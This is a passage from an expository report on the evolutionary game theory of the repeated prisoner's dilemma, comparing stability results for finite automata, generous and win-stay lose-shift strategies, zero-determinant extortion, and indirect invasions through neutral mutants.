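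ALLD fails this test because, in an endless game, GRIM can invade it however rare GRIM is, as in Maskin's account. GRIM's extra state doesn't prevent this, because complexity is compared last. Signalling mutants like those in Fudenberg and Maskin's argument can invade other residents that cooperate only part of the time. These residents have no spare state in which to punish a signal forever, so a mutant that gets no answer can return to a best reply without losing payoff. Binmore and Samuelson conclude that a stable automaton must cooperate with itself in every round after some opening phase, and they extend the result to populations in which different automata coexist.

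Tat for Tit passes the modified test with the running payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD would average exactly 3 against it, tying the first comparison, and would then win the second. Avoiding this requires 2R > T + P, the same condition that WSLS has to meet in a very long game with mistakes.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) reaches the opposite conclusion by making a small change to the test. It also assumes an endless game in which complexity only breaks ties, but it applies the tie-breaker to each pairing separately. A mutant that earns as much as the resident against the resident, but has more states, therefore cannot invade, however well mutants do against each other. This means GRIM cannot invade ALLD.

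Volij proves that ALLD is the only ESS under these assumptions. Any equilibrium automaton with at least two states has a copy with the same number of states that goes through them in the same order whatever the opponent does. The copy and the original behave identically when they play each other or themselves, and they are equally complex, so the copy is a neutral mutant. But the copy never retaliates, so ALLD does better against it than it does against itself. ALLD has no such copy because it has only one state. Penalizing complicated transitions as well as states would not help the cooperative strategies, since a copy that ignores its opponent would then have a smaller penalty than the original.

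Volij objects that a strategy can pass Binmore and Samuelson's modified test without being a Nash equilibrium. Suppose only two automata are available. One has three states and cooperates until its opponent has defected twice, after which it defects forever. The other has two states and defects until its opponent cooperates, after which it cooperates forever. Every pairing leads to full cooperation except two copies of the two-state automaton, which defect forever. The three-state automaton passes the test because the two-state automaton does badly against itself. Yet a single player in a population of three-state automata would do better to switch to the two-state automaton, which earns the same average payoff with fewer states.

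Swinkels and Samuelson (2003) trace the disagreement to the order in which two quantities become small. The comparison between GRIM and ALLD shows how this works. If a share x of the population plays GRIM in an endless game, GRIM earns 1 + 2x − 2k and ALLD earns 1 − k, so GRIM does better when

x > k/2

If the cost of a state, k, is 0.01, GRIM needs half a per cent of the population to invade ALLD. Volij's test amounts to holding k above zero while the mutants' share of the population, x, shrinks, so ALLD survives, whereas Binmore and Samuelson's holds x above zero while k shrinks, so GRIM invades. The right test depends on whether mutants are scarce compared with the cost of a state, and neither theory alone determines that.

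### A real cost and a finite game

Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, rejected the assumptions behind both tests. Successive generations cannot each play a game that never ends. A rule that applies only to ties would also hardly ever apply, because mutants never disappear completely under the replicator dynamics, so two strategies hardly ever earn exactly the same payoff. Schlag therefore used a δ below 1 and subtracted a small cost per state from each player's payoff.

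Discounting alone makes Binmore and Samuelson's test much weaker. Signalling now lowers a player's payoff, and Schlag notes that any equilibrium automaton passes the test if it returns to its first state after every unexpected move. The test then allows the same range of payoffs as Nash equilibrium. Their case for full cooperation relies on an endless game without discounting, as well as on ranking complexity last.

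Schlag looked for asymptotically stable sets. If a population starts close enough to such a set, it stays close and eventually returns to it. The only such set that contains a pure strategy is the one consisting of ALLD alone. Any other candidate has to include all the look-alikes of its strategy, because nothing pushes the population back when one of them becomes more common by drift, and some of these look-alikes are easy to exploit.

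In a Tat for Tit population, one look-alike defects until its opponent defects, then cooperates forever. Schlag calls it toothless because it never retaliates once it starts cooperating. A three-state invader can tell the two apart by defecting again in round two. If the opponent retaliates, the invader goes back to cooperating, and if not, it defects forever. At δ = 0.75, the invader earns 2.41 against Tat for Tit and 3.25 against the toothless look-alike, while the residents earn 2.5. Ignoring the cost of its third state, the invader earns more on average than the residents when the toothless share exceeds one ninth.

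The same tester can protect Tat for Tit if it is present from the start. Tat for Tit earns 1.66 against the tester and the toothless look-alike only 0.25, so when testers begin to spread, they reduce the toothless look-alike's share and thereby their own advantage. Schlag proves that if δ is close enough to 1, k is small and some testers are present, a set containing Tat for Tit is asymptotically stable. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, the population returns to this set as long as all strategies other than Tat for Tit and its retaliating look-alike make up less than about an eighth of the population. This bound does not vanish as players become more patient and the cost of states falls, whereas ALLD's resistance does, as it did when states had no cost.

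Under somewhat stricter conditions on the payoffs, Schlag finds that only ALLD, Tat for Tit and that retaliating look-alike have this kind of stability. One condition is that T − R exceeds P − S, which the payoffs in our running example do not meet because both differences equal 1. Binmore makes a broader argument for "mean machines", which open by defecting to find out whether the opponent is exploitable. He cites long simulations by Probst in which strategies like TFT did well at first but mean machines eventually won. Probst imposed no binding limit on complexity, so those results do not depend on giving simplicity a decisive advantage.

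### The folk theorem returns

*Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (Cooper, 1996) changes Binmore and Samuelson's model only by charging a real cost for complexity. The game is still endless, and the test is ordinary neutral stability. If the cost is small enough, neutrally stable automata can have payoffs close to any value between P and R.

Cooper attributed the difference between his results and Binmore and Samuelson's to the cost of complexity. Volij replied, persuasively, that the difference comes from the stability test. The ordinary ESS test selects ALLD whether complexity is a tie-breaker or a real cost, and neutral stability gives a folk theorem in both cases. Cooperative automata fail the strict ESS test because of copies that don't punish defection, but neutral stability tolerates these copies because they do no better than the residents.

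| Study | Length of the game | Role of complexity | Test | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore and Samuelson | Endless | Breaks ties left after all payoff comparisons | Modified ESS | Full cooperation after an opening phase |
| Volij | Endless | Breaks ties within each pairing | ESS | ALLD only |
| Schlag | δ below 1 | Small real cost | Return to a set under the replicator dynamics | ALLD; also a set with Tat for Tit if testers are present |
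| Cooper | Endless | Small real cost | Neutral stability | Almost any level of cooperation |

van Veelen and García extended Cooper's result to δ below 1, where the opening defections leave gaps in the range of stable payoffs. At δ = 0.75, a neutrally stable strategy that defects once before it first cooperates earns between 2.29 and 2.5 before costs. One that defects twice earns between 1.73 and 2.13, and longer openings lead to lower ranges. No neutrally stable strategy can therefore earn between 2.13 and 2.29, or more than 2.5. Full cooperation from the first round, which TFT and GRIM can sustain when states are free, is impossible at any positive cost. If δ is below P/R, which is one third here, only ALLD remains.

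ALLD also has a uniform invasion barrier when states are costly. This is a share of the population, above zero, below which every possible mutant does worse than the residents. An ordinary invasion barrier applies to one particular mutant, and with infinitely many mutants the barriers could be arbitrarily small. For ALLD with the running payoffs, the lowest barrier is

(1/δ − 1 + k/δ)/2

and GRIM is one of the mutants that attain it. At δ = 0.75 and k = 0.01, it is 17.3 per cent. Mutants that always defect among themselves but have more states than ALLD cannot invade at any share, because they only add to their costs.

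ALLD is safe from indirect invasions as long as k is above zero, but no cooperative equilibrium has comparable protection. In an indirect invasion of a cooperative equilibrium, a copy of the resident strategy that doesn't punish defection spreads by drift, at no disadvantage, and makes it profitable for ALLD to enter. This suggests that populations would spend nearly all their time defecting, even if the cost per state were close to zero.

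### Why cheap states do not lead to permanent defection

The simulations by van Veelen and García, which use the running payoffs, do not support this. The two researchers compared costs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per state with no cost, in finite populations where new strategies keep arising by mutation. Average cooperation rose as the cost fell, and approached the level without costs. In the published version of their study, they conclude that cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and that level, depending on the cost and the population size.

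ALLD is an ESS at every positive cost k. At δ = 0.75, its uniform invasion barrier approaches one sixth as k shrinks toward zero. At k = 0, STFT becomes neutral and the barrier disappears, so ALLD is no longer an ESS. A finite population has no such jump, because a slightly inferior strategy can reach fixation by chance, meaning that everyone ends up playing it.

Suppose one individual dies at a time, and its replacement copies a member of the population with probability proportional to payoff. If states have no cost, a single STFT mutant in a population of 100 defectors has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. That chance falls to 0.95 per cent at k = 0.001, 0.58 per cent at k = 0.01, and about one in a million at k = 0.1. Once STFT is common, TFT can invade, because it does better against STFT than STFT does. So although a very small cost makes ALLD an ESS, it barely hinders this route from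 defection to cooperation.

Cooperation also lasts longer when the cost per state is low. TFT is not an equilibrium at any positive cost, but if ALLC's advantage is only 0.001, ALLC replaces TFT only slightly faster than it would by drift. Costs still reduce cooperation somewhat, because populations usually need more complex strategies to reach cooperation and often leave it through simpler ones.

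Selection against costly states is more effective in large populations. With 1,000 defectors and k = 0.01, an STFT mutant's chance of taking over is about four in ten million, compared with one in a thousand if states have no cost. Van Veelen and García varied the population size from 2 to 1,024 at this cost, with δ = 0.85, and found that larger populations cooperated less. A complexity cost that is negligible among a hundred players can therefore be decisive among thousands.

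Volij describes a process in which defection does win permanently. Each player looks at the strategies of a sample of fewer than half the population and adopts a best reply, choosing at random if several are equally good. As long as there is an upper limit on the number of states a strategy can have, everyone ends up playing ALLD. No one in a population of defectors ever switches to STFT, because these players never adopt a strategy that costs even slightly more and gains them nothing. The result depends on this precision, which selection in a finite population lacks.

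In endless games, populations can leave ALLD more directly. At k = 0.01, two TFT mutants among 100 players already earn more than the defectors, whereas among 10,000 players it takes about fifty. Van Veelen and García found almost no cooperation at k = 0.1 and more as the cost fell, but not the full cooperation that Binmore and Samuelson's theory would suggest. Binmore and Samuelson's test excludes every strategy with an unused state, because a simpler mutant can match its payoffs. When the cost of a state is close to zero, this disadvantage almost disappears, and strategies with unused punishment states last nearly as long as they would without costs. Some of them cooperate only part of the time and answer any unexpected move with permanent defection, so a mutant cannot signal to them without permanently losing their cooperation.

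## The claim that generous or win-stay, lose-shift strategies win

Nobody can simulate all the strategies of the iterated game, and García and van Veelen note that researchers often restrict the set to keep the mathematics tractable. A common restriction is to let players remember only the last round. With this restriction, a few strategies do so well that they can look like the natural end point of evolution. Sun, Su and Wang (2025) name tit-for-tat (TFT), generous TFT and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) as the influential ones.

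### From tit for tat to generous tit for tat

The case for generosity began with simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they used reactive strategies, which cooperate with probability p if the opponent just cooperated and with probability q if the opponent just defected. They excluded probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so every player sometimes made the wrong move. Each run began with a representative sample of these strategies, whose shares of the population then changed according to their payoffs.

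Most runs ended with almost everyone defecting, but the outcome changed if the sample included a strategy very close to TFT. Defectors still spread at first, but once they had eliminated the players they could exploit, the few remaining reciprocators overtook them. A more forgiving strategy, generous tit for tat (GTFT), then replaced the TFT-like one. Other reactive strategies died out when Nowak and Sigmund later introduced them at 1 per cent.

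TFT loses out because players make mistakes. In a very long game, two TFT players who occasionally make mistakes spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so with the payoffs used throughout this report they average (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2, however rare the mistakes. GTFT always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it also cooperates after a share q of defections, which restores cooperation after a mistake.

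There is a limit to how much it can forgive. With the running payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 now and raises the chance that a GTFT opponent cooperates in the next round by 1 − q. That cooperation is worth 3, so in a long game exploiting GTFT doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 1, or q ≤ 2/3. Molander had derived the general limit in 1985:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With Axelrod's payoffs this is 1/3. (The encyclopedia gives 25 per cent, which doesn't follow from the formula it prints.)

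### A longer list of strategies and a different winner

Nowak and Sigmund changed their minds a year later, after letting players respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's. Each population began with players who chose at random. Every hundred generations, a small amount of a randomly chosen memory-one strategy entered the population, again with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. After ten million generations, 90 per cent of the runs had reached steady cooperation. Strategies close to WSLS dominated 91.7 per cent of these, and TFT and GTFT together dominated less than a tenth.

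Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, attribute WSLS's success to its ability, which TFT lacks, to correct mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators (ALLC). A WSLS player who defects against ALLC by accident earns 4, so it keeps defecting until another accident occurs. In a long game with rare mistakes, WSLS averages 3.5 per round against ALLC, and ALLC averages 1.5. Selection therefore removes ALLC from a WSLS population, where residents earn almost 3 with each other, whereas ALLC can drift into a TFT population when nobody errs.

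In Bruce Linster's simulations from the same period, GRIM won instead, generally coming to make up more than half the population. TFT, WSLS, ALLC and a strategy that forgives after one round of retaliation survived in smaller numbers, and under a few conditions the mix of strategies cycled. Linster used the 26 distinct strategies that an automaton with at most two states can play, all deterministic and free of mistakes. He tried mutation that could turn any strategy into any other, and mutation that could alter only one link in the automaton. Mutants arrived in tiny numbers in some runs and as 1 per cent of the population in others, and some runs penalized complexity.

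Linster's strategies were almost the same as Nowak and Sigmund's with the randomness removed. The encyclopedia's explanation for the different result is that GRIM does badly against itself when players make mistakes. This seems right, though the two sets of simulations also differed in how they introduced mutants.

### How long a population spends at each strategy

A simulation can have a most common strategy without ever settling on it. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT, and found that they cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. Their model subtracts a small amount from TFT's payoff for its complexity, which leaves ALLD as the only strict Nash equilibrium, but the time average can still be concentrated entirely on TFT.

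The running example shows how this can happen even without that cost. Suppose mutations are rare, all three strategies are equally likely to arise, and players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. In a population of 20 at δ = 0.75, a single ALLD mutant takes over from ALLC with probability 0.32, a TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with probability 0.053, and an ALLC mutant takes over from TFT by drift with probability 0.05. The population leaves ALLC quickly and the other two slowly, so it spends about 51 per cent of its time at TFT, 42 per cent at ALLD and 7 per cent at ALLC.

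With 100 players, the figures are 29, 70 and 1 per cent, because TFT must now reach about 17 players before it has an advantage over ALLD. In longer games, TFT needs far fewer players to gain that advantage. It then displaces ALLD much faster than ALLC can drift in, and the population can spend nearly all its time at TFT.

The same three strategies give the opposite result in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007), where games are endless, players make mistakes, and the population is very large. The population then spends all its time playing ALLD. Mistakes reduce what TFT players earn with each other from 3 to 2, while ALLC still earns almost 3 against them, so selection rather than drift replaces TFT with ALLC. Mistakes also leave TFT slightly worse off than ALLD against defectors. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, TFT needs to make up about 1 per cent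 of the population to overcome this disadvantage. That is one player in a population of 100 but 100 players in a population of 10,000, and the chance that TFT spreads that far from a single mutant falls exponentially as the population grows.

Adding WSLS brings cooperation back. Imhof and colleagues describe payoffs by the cost c of cooperating and the benefit b it gives the other player. The running payoffs correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. In an endless game with very rare mistakes, WSLS averages b − c with itself and −c/2 against ALLD, which averages b/2 against WSLS and 0 with itself. If the two are equally common, WSLS does better when

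(b − c) − c/2 > b/2, which rearranges to b > 3c

This is the condition for WSLS to win when selection is weak and TFT is absent, whether or not ALLC is present. When TFT is present, it displaces the defectors, so WSLS needs only b > 2c, the condition for a population of WSLS players to resist ALLD. TFT never wins in this four-strategy model, but it makes cooperation possible at lower benefits.

### Strategies that fix how two payoffs are related

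In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson drew attention to a class of memory-one strategies that seemed to give a player much more control. A zero-determinant (ZD) strategy A imposes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever strategy B the opponent uses:

V(B, A) − κ = χ [V(A, B) − κ]

A player chooses the baseline κ, between P and R, and the slope χ, within limits that the payoffs set. If χ = 0, the opponent gets κ regardless of how they play. The random strategy described earlier, against which everyone earns 2, also fixes the opponent's payoff, but in a discounted game. TFT has χ = 1, because over a long game neither player can get appreciably ahead.

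Extortionate strategies set κ = P and χ between 0 and 1, so the opponent can improve on mutual defection only by giving the extortioner a larger improvement. With the payoffs used here, one such strategy cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after being exploited, 0.5 after exploiting the other player, and never after mutual defection. Its slope χ is 1/2, and it never does worse than its opponent. It averages 3.29 against ALLC, which averages 2.14, and 1.84 against WSLS, which averages 1.42.

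But two extortioners eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so each averages only 1. A WSLS mutant among extortioners earns 1.42, so it can invade. An extortioner cannot invade a population of WSLS players, because it earns 1.84 while the residents earn 3. WSLS therefore replaces this extortion strategy from any starting share, even though it loses every match against an extortioner.

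Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same for ZD strategies that fix the opponent's payoff. With Axelrod's payoffs, their example holds every opponent to 2 and earns 2.45 against WSLS. Two players using it therefore earn 2 each, while two WSLS players earn 3 each. WSLS drove the ZD strategy to extinction even when ZD players began as 90 per cent of the population, and simulations with 1,024 individual players agreed with the equations.

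Adami and Hintze then seeded a population with this ZD strategy and allowed it to mutate. It evolved into a generous cooperator that answers mutual defection with cooperation 42 per cent of the time. If only these two strategies had competed, the ZD strategy would have won, because it earns 2.125 against the cooperator, while the cooperator earns 2.11 against itself. But most of the ZD strategy's mutants were not ZD strategies, and the population evolved away from ZD through them. Adami and Hintze accept that ZD players who recognise each other could cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

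Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in 2013 that extortion does well only in very small populations, where lowering a rival's payoff matters nearly as much as raising one's own. Populations of more than about ten players spent almost no time near extortionate strategies. Extortioners could still help cooperation start. In a model with a few strategies, ALLD predominated at every population size without extortioners, but WSLS predominated above fifty players with them. The example above suggests that this happens because an extortioner earns the same as ALLD in a long game against defectors, so it can spread by drift, and WSLS can then invade.

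### Partners and evolutionary robustness

Generous ZD strategies use the opposite baseline, κ = R. Any departure from full cooperation lowers the generous player's payoff more than the opponent's. These strategies belong to a broader class that Ethan Akin called "good" and that later authors usually call partner strategies. Two players using partner strategies each earn R, and neither can gain by switching. In a long game with the payoffs used in this report, TFT, GTFT and WSLS are all partner strategies, although they respond to defection very differently.

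Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for the partners that last in a finite population. They call a resident strategy evolutionarily robust if no mutant has more than a 1/N chance of replacing it in a population of N. That is the chance a neutral mutant has, so selection never favours the replacement of a robust resident. When selection is weak and the population large, the condition for resident A and mutant B is

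V(B, B) + 2V(B, A) ≤ V(A, B) + 2V(A, A)

A fully cooperative resident earns R with itself, and no mutant can average more than R with its own kind if R exceeds the average of T and S. It is therefore enough that

R − V(B, A) ≥ ½ [R − V(A, B)]

The mutant must lose at least half as much as the resident does whenever the two don't fully cooperate. For a generous ZD strategy, this means χ must be at least about 1/2. The exact minimum is (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is 0.508 in a population of 100.

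This limits forgiveness more tightly than Molander's formula does. If a player always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a share q of defections, then with the running payoffs in a long game, the opponent's loss is (2 − 3q)/(2 + q) times the player's own. The ratio is at least 1/2 only if q is at most 2/7, or about 29 per cent. GTFT forgives two thirds of defections, which makes the ratio zero. An ALLD player earns 3 against GTFT, the same as GTFT players earn together, while GTFT earns only 0.33 against ALLD. Selection therefore favours ALLD as a replacement.

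WSLS is not robust either. When a constant defector (ALLD) meets a WSLS player, the defector earns 0.5 less than under full cooperation, and the WSLS player earns 2.5 less. ALLD can't exploit this successfully because defectors earn only 1 with each other, but a mutant that defects against WSLS and cooperates with its own kind can. For this mutant, the left side of the robustness condition is 3 + 5 = 8, and the right side is 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. Stewart and Plotkin constructed a specific strategy that selection favours over WSLS.

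Stewart and Plotkin also let populations explore all memory-one strategies, with b = 3 and c = 1, until ten million mutants had taken over in turn. Except when very small, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near robust ZD strategies as chance would predict. Chance would predict very little time there, because the region contains only a tiny fraction of all strategies, so populations could still have spent most of their time elsewhere. Populations also strongly favoured strategies near WSLS. When Stewart and Plotkin pitted generous ZD strategies directly against the classic ones, the winner depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

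Robustness is close to neutral stability and leaves the same gap, since ALLC can still replace any robust partner by drift.

### When results carry over to longer memories

Press and Dyson proved that if one player in an endless game remembers only the previous round, any opponent with a longer memory could be replaced by some memory-one opponent without changing either player's average payoff. A memory-one strategy therefore only has to be checked against memory-one replies to find out whether it is a Nash equilibrium.

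The theorem covers V(A, B) and V(B, A), but stability also depends on V(B, B). Two mutants with long memories may reach an outcome together that no memory-one pair could. This does not affect the robustness condition for a fully cooperative resident, because V(B, B) cannot exceed R at any length of memory, and Stewart and Plotkin's result for generous strategies holds against all opponents. But if residents are inefficient and earn 2 with each other, mutants that need several rounds to recognise each other may still earn 3 together, and a test limited to memory-one mutants can miss them.

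How often a strategy appears in memory-one simulations doesn't generalize to settings with longer memory. These simulations couldn't produce TF2T, the neutral mutant in Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, because it needs two rounds of memory. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), high levels of cooperation usually evolve only if b/c exceeds a threshold that depends on memory length. For one round of memory, the threshold is two.

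### Changing the conditions changes the winner

Even among strategies with one round of memory, adding one more strategy can reverse the result. Imhof and colleagues added GTFT to ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS and calculated the share of time a population of 10,000 would spend at each strategy when mutations are rare. The table gives the most common strategy and its share of the time, with c = 1.

| Strategies available | b = 1.5 | b = 2 | b = 2.5 |
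|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | ALLD, 97% | ALLD, 92% | WSLS, 97% |
| With GTFT, q = 1/10 | GTFT, 63% | GTFT, 67% | WSLS, 94% |
| With GTFT, q = 1/3 | ALLD, 95% | GTFT, 49% | WSLS, 93% |
| With GTFT, q = 1/2 | ALLD, 98% | ALLD, 89% | WSLS, 96% |

At b = 1.5, adding a single strategy turns a defecting population into a mostly cooperative one, but only if that strategy rarely forgives. At b = 3, which corresponds to the running payoffs, the population spends nearly all its time playing WSLS in every row. The case for WSLS is therefore strong when cooperation is very productive, games are long and these are the only competitors.

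The choice of strategies can also favour cooperation even without selection. Two of the three strategies in the 2005 model cooperate with their own kind, so a population that drifted at random would spend two thirds of its time at one of them. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) used the running payoffs to compare this set with the full set of strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. The three-strategy model overestimated cooperation modestly but noticeably. In the full set, a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects could be about as common as ALLD, although most modellers would have left it out as pointless.

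A larger set of strategies may also have different stepping stones. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) separates the effects of memory and randomness by comparing deterministic and random versions of reactive and memory-one strategies. Among the four deterministic reactive strategies, only TFT has an advantage as a mutant in a population of 100 defectors, with a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. ALLC then invades TFT, and defectors invade ALLC. The fourth strategy, which does the opposite of TFT, can also undermine ALLC.

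*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that cooperative players resemble WSLS when both move at once, but resemble GTFT and other forgiving strategies when they take turns. Imhof and colleagues had already pointed out that WSLS doesn't correct mistakes in the alternating game. Both patterns persist in games that last 25 rounds on average, but in further simulations cooperation was unlikely to evolve in games shorter than about ten rounds. Pairs in the running example play only four rounds on average, so cooperation may be unlikely to evolve there.

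As noise increases, forgiveness first helps a strategy and then hurts it. In a tournament where each move had a 10 per cent chance of changing, TFT finished sixth out of 21, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. TF2T finished ahead of it, but so did two versions of Downing, a program that had done poorly in Axelrod's tournaments. Downing estimates how responsive its opponent is. As the mistake rate approaches one half, a TFT player's moves become random, and the best reply to random play is constant defection.

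The best amount of forgiveness also depends on which other strategies are present. Patrick Grim, Gary Mar and Paul St Denis simulated players on a grid who played only their neighbours. When the simulation started with a hundred evenly spaced reactive strategies, a version of TFT that forgave 10% of defections tended to take over. When it started with eight reactive strategies chosen at random, one that forgave 60% often won.

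### A library of 230 strategies

Tournament organizers can hardly avoid hand-picking the competitors, but they can include many more of them. In 2015, Vincent Knight created Axelrod-Python, a public software library that now includes about 230 strategies from the literature and from contributors. Researchers have since used it to train new strategies, including tables of replies to recent moves, finite automata whose moves and transitions adapt, and small neural networks. These strategies do well against many different selections from the library, and one of the neural networks would have beaten TFT in either of Axelrod's tournaments.

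Axelrod attributed good performance to four properties, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists as niceness, retaliation, forgiveness and clarity. The trained strategies' success counts against clarity, since it is difficult to work out what one of them will do at a given moment. Nikoleta Glynatsi, Knight and Marc Harper found that successful strategies across many tournaments tended to cooperate about as often as the average player around them. On this evidence, a good level of cooperation depends on the opponents, so no fixed degree of generosity is best.

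The library has its own bias, because contributors probably try to write strategies that beat the existing ones, and the maintainers would presumably reject a thousand near-copies of ALLC. In the full game, mutation produces such near-copies, which differ only in unused instructions. Success against a fixed library also doesn't show whether a strategy would survive once it had become common and new mutants kept arriving. García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of a given memory length where possible. There are too many strategies with longer memories to include at once, so the alternative is to specify only how a program encodes strategies and let mutation determine their memory length.

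## The view that every equilibrium can be left through a neutral mutant

A neutrally stable strategy such as TFT has no mutant that does better than it while rare. The definition doesn't cover what happens once a neutral mutant becomes common, which can happen through drift in any finite population. Van Veelen and García therefore hold that neutral stability gives no lasting protection. García and van Veelen proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that gives an advantage to a second mutant that could not have invaded the original residents. They call this an indirect invasion. If players make no mistakes, ALLC is a neutral mutant of TFT, generous TFT and WSLS, and ALLD can invade ALLC, so all three strategies are equally vulnerable to indirect invasion.

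### Equal and better performers

Van Veelen devised a test in 2012 to separate neutrally stable strategies whose neutral mutants are harmless from those whose neutral mutants let something else in. Narang and Shaiju, in *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, state it by sorting the possible mutants. For a resident strategy A, a mutant B is an equal performer if

V(B, A) = V(A, A) and V(A, B) = V(B, B)

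which makes it a neutral mutant in the sense used so far. B is a better performer if

V(B, A) > V(A, A), or V(B, A) = V(A, A) and V(B, B) > V(A, B)

Any other mutant does worse than A, and selection removes it while it is rare. No mutant does better than an NSS, and every mutant does worse than an ESS.

A strategy A is robust against indirect invasions (RAII) if it has no better performers and no chain of neutral mutants leads from it to a strategy that does have one. Formally, the second condition rules out any sequence B₁, B₂, …, Bₘ, with m at least 2, in which B₁ is an equal performer against A, each later strategy up to Bₘ₋₁ is an equal performer against the one before it, and Bₘ is a better performer against Bₘ₋₁. Every ESS is RAII, and every RAII strategy is an NSS. TFT is an NSS but not RAII, because ALLC is an equal performer against TFT and ALLD is a better performer against ALLC.

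The definition allows long chains because drift can change many things before selection acts on any of them. In the iterated game, two strategies that both make the resident's moves whenever nobody deviates also make those moves against each other. A population can therefore change one unused instruction after another while everyone's payoff stays the same. Memory-one strategies can drift in a similar way. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* cites work by LaPorte and colleagues on strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation. In an endless game, such a strategy earns the full cooperative payoff with itself whatever its other three probabilities are, so drift can alter all three.

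### Sets that are stable as a whole

A strategy that is RAII can still disappear, since its neutral mutants may replace it by drift, but the group it belongs to persists. Such a group is called an evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, a concept Bernhard Thomas introduced in 1985. It is a closed set of Nash equilibria in which every member A meets a version of Maynard Smith's second comparison. If some B earns as much against A as A does, then V(A, B) must be at least V(B, B), and strictly greater if B lies outside the set. An ESS on its own is an ES set with one member.

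Van Veelen and García give a small example, in which each row shows what that strategy earns.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B earn the same in every population, so neither is an ESS and their shares can drift freely. Whatever their shares, C earns nothing against either of them, while they earn at least 1 against each other. The set of all mixtures of A and B is therefore an ES set, and both strategies are RAII.

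Van Veelen proved that, in general, a strategy is RAII exactly when it belongs to a minimal ES set, which consists of the strategy and everything that a chain of neutral mutants can reach from it. Suppose A is RAII, and collect all the strategies that such chains can reach. If any strategy outperformed one of them, a chain from A could continue to it, and A would not be RAII. If a strategy outside the collection performed equally well, a chain could reach it too, so it would already be in the collection. Every outsider therefore does worse. Conversely, suppose A belongs to an ES set. Outsiders strictly lose to members, so every chain of neutral mutants from A stays in the set. No strategy outperforms a member of the set, so A is RAII.

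The result is useful because ES sets are asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics. A population that starts close enough to an ES set stays close and returns to it, though not necessarily to the same point in it. Narang and Shaiju, who extended the equivalence to games in which players have different roles, point out that if one member of the set is RAII, all are.

A game in which no strategy is RAII therefore has no ES sets, but it may still have asymptotically stable sets of other kinds. For example, Schlag's set around Tat for Tit, which testers protect, is asymptotically stable even though Tat for Tit has look-alikes that don't punish invaders and is not RAII. A strategy that is not RAII and its neutral mutants cannot resist every invasion on their own, but a larger mixture of strategies might.

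### From tit for tat to defection

The threshold of 5/9 for ALLC's drift into a TFT population comes from comparing a rare defector's average payoff with the cooperators' 3. If y is ALLC's share, the defector does better when

1.75(1 − y) + 4y > 3, which rearranges to y > 1.25/2.25 = 5/9

Doing better at first is not the same as taking over, however. Defectors harm ALLC more than TFT, so their arrival changes the mixture that let them in. If x is the share of TFT and z the share of ALLD, TFT's payoff exceeds the population average by

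z(1.5x − 0.25)

TFT's share therefore grows whenever defectors are present and that share is above one sixth. Suppose ALLC has drifted to two thirds of the population when a few defectors appear. Under the replicator dynamics, the defectors increase to about 10 per cent and ALLC declines. TFT then becomes common enough to drive the defectors out, and ALLC is left with about 40 per cent, so the failed invasion has reversed much of the drift.

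Defectors take over by selection alone only if ALLC's share has passed 5/6 when they arrive. If it is between 5/9 and 5/6, they reduce ALLC's share but don't take over. TFT still fails the formal test, because the test sets no limit on how common ALLC can become. But the timing of mutations matters. Defectors that keep appearing while ALLC is drifting upwards can push it back, whereas a long period without them gives ALLC time to drift past 5/6.

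### From defection to cooperation

The path out of ALLD starts with its neutral mutant STFT. García and van Veelen use Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat as the invader, which always cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player's last move.

Against ALLD, the invader earns 0 in rounds one and two and 1 in each later round. Rounds three onwards carry a weight of 0.75², so its average is 0.5625. Against STFT it earns 0 in round one, but STFT answers with cooperation in round two, just as the invader cooperates for the second time, and both then cooperate for good. That gives 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If s is STFT's share, the invader does better than the residents when

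0.5625(1 − s) + 2.25s > 1, which rearranges to s > 0.4375/1.6875 = 7/27

or about 26 per cent.

Ordinary TFT gains its advantage at the same share of STFT as Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat does. Compared with the residents' payoff of 1, TFT loses 0.25 against ALLD and gains 0.71 against STFT. Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat's loss and gain are both 1.75 times as large, so selection acts on it faster but the threshold is the same.

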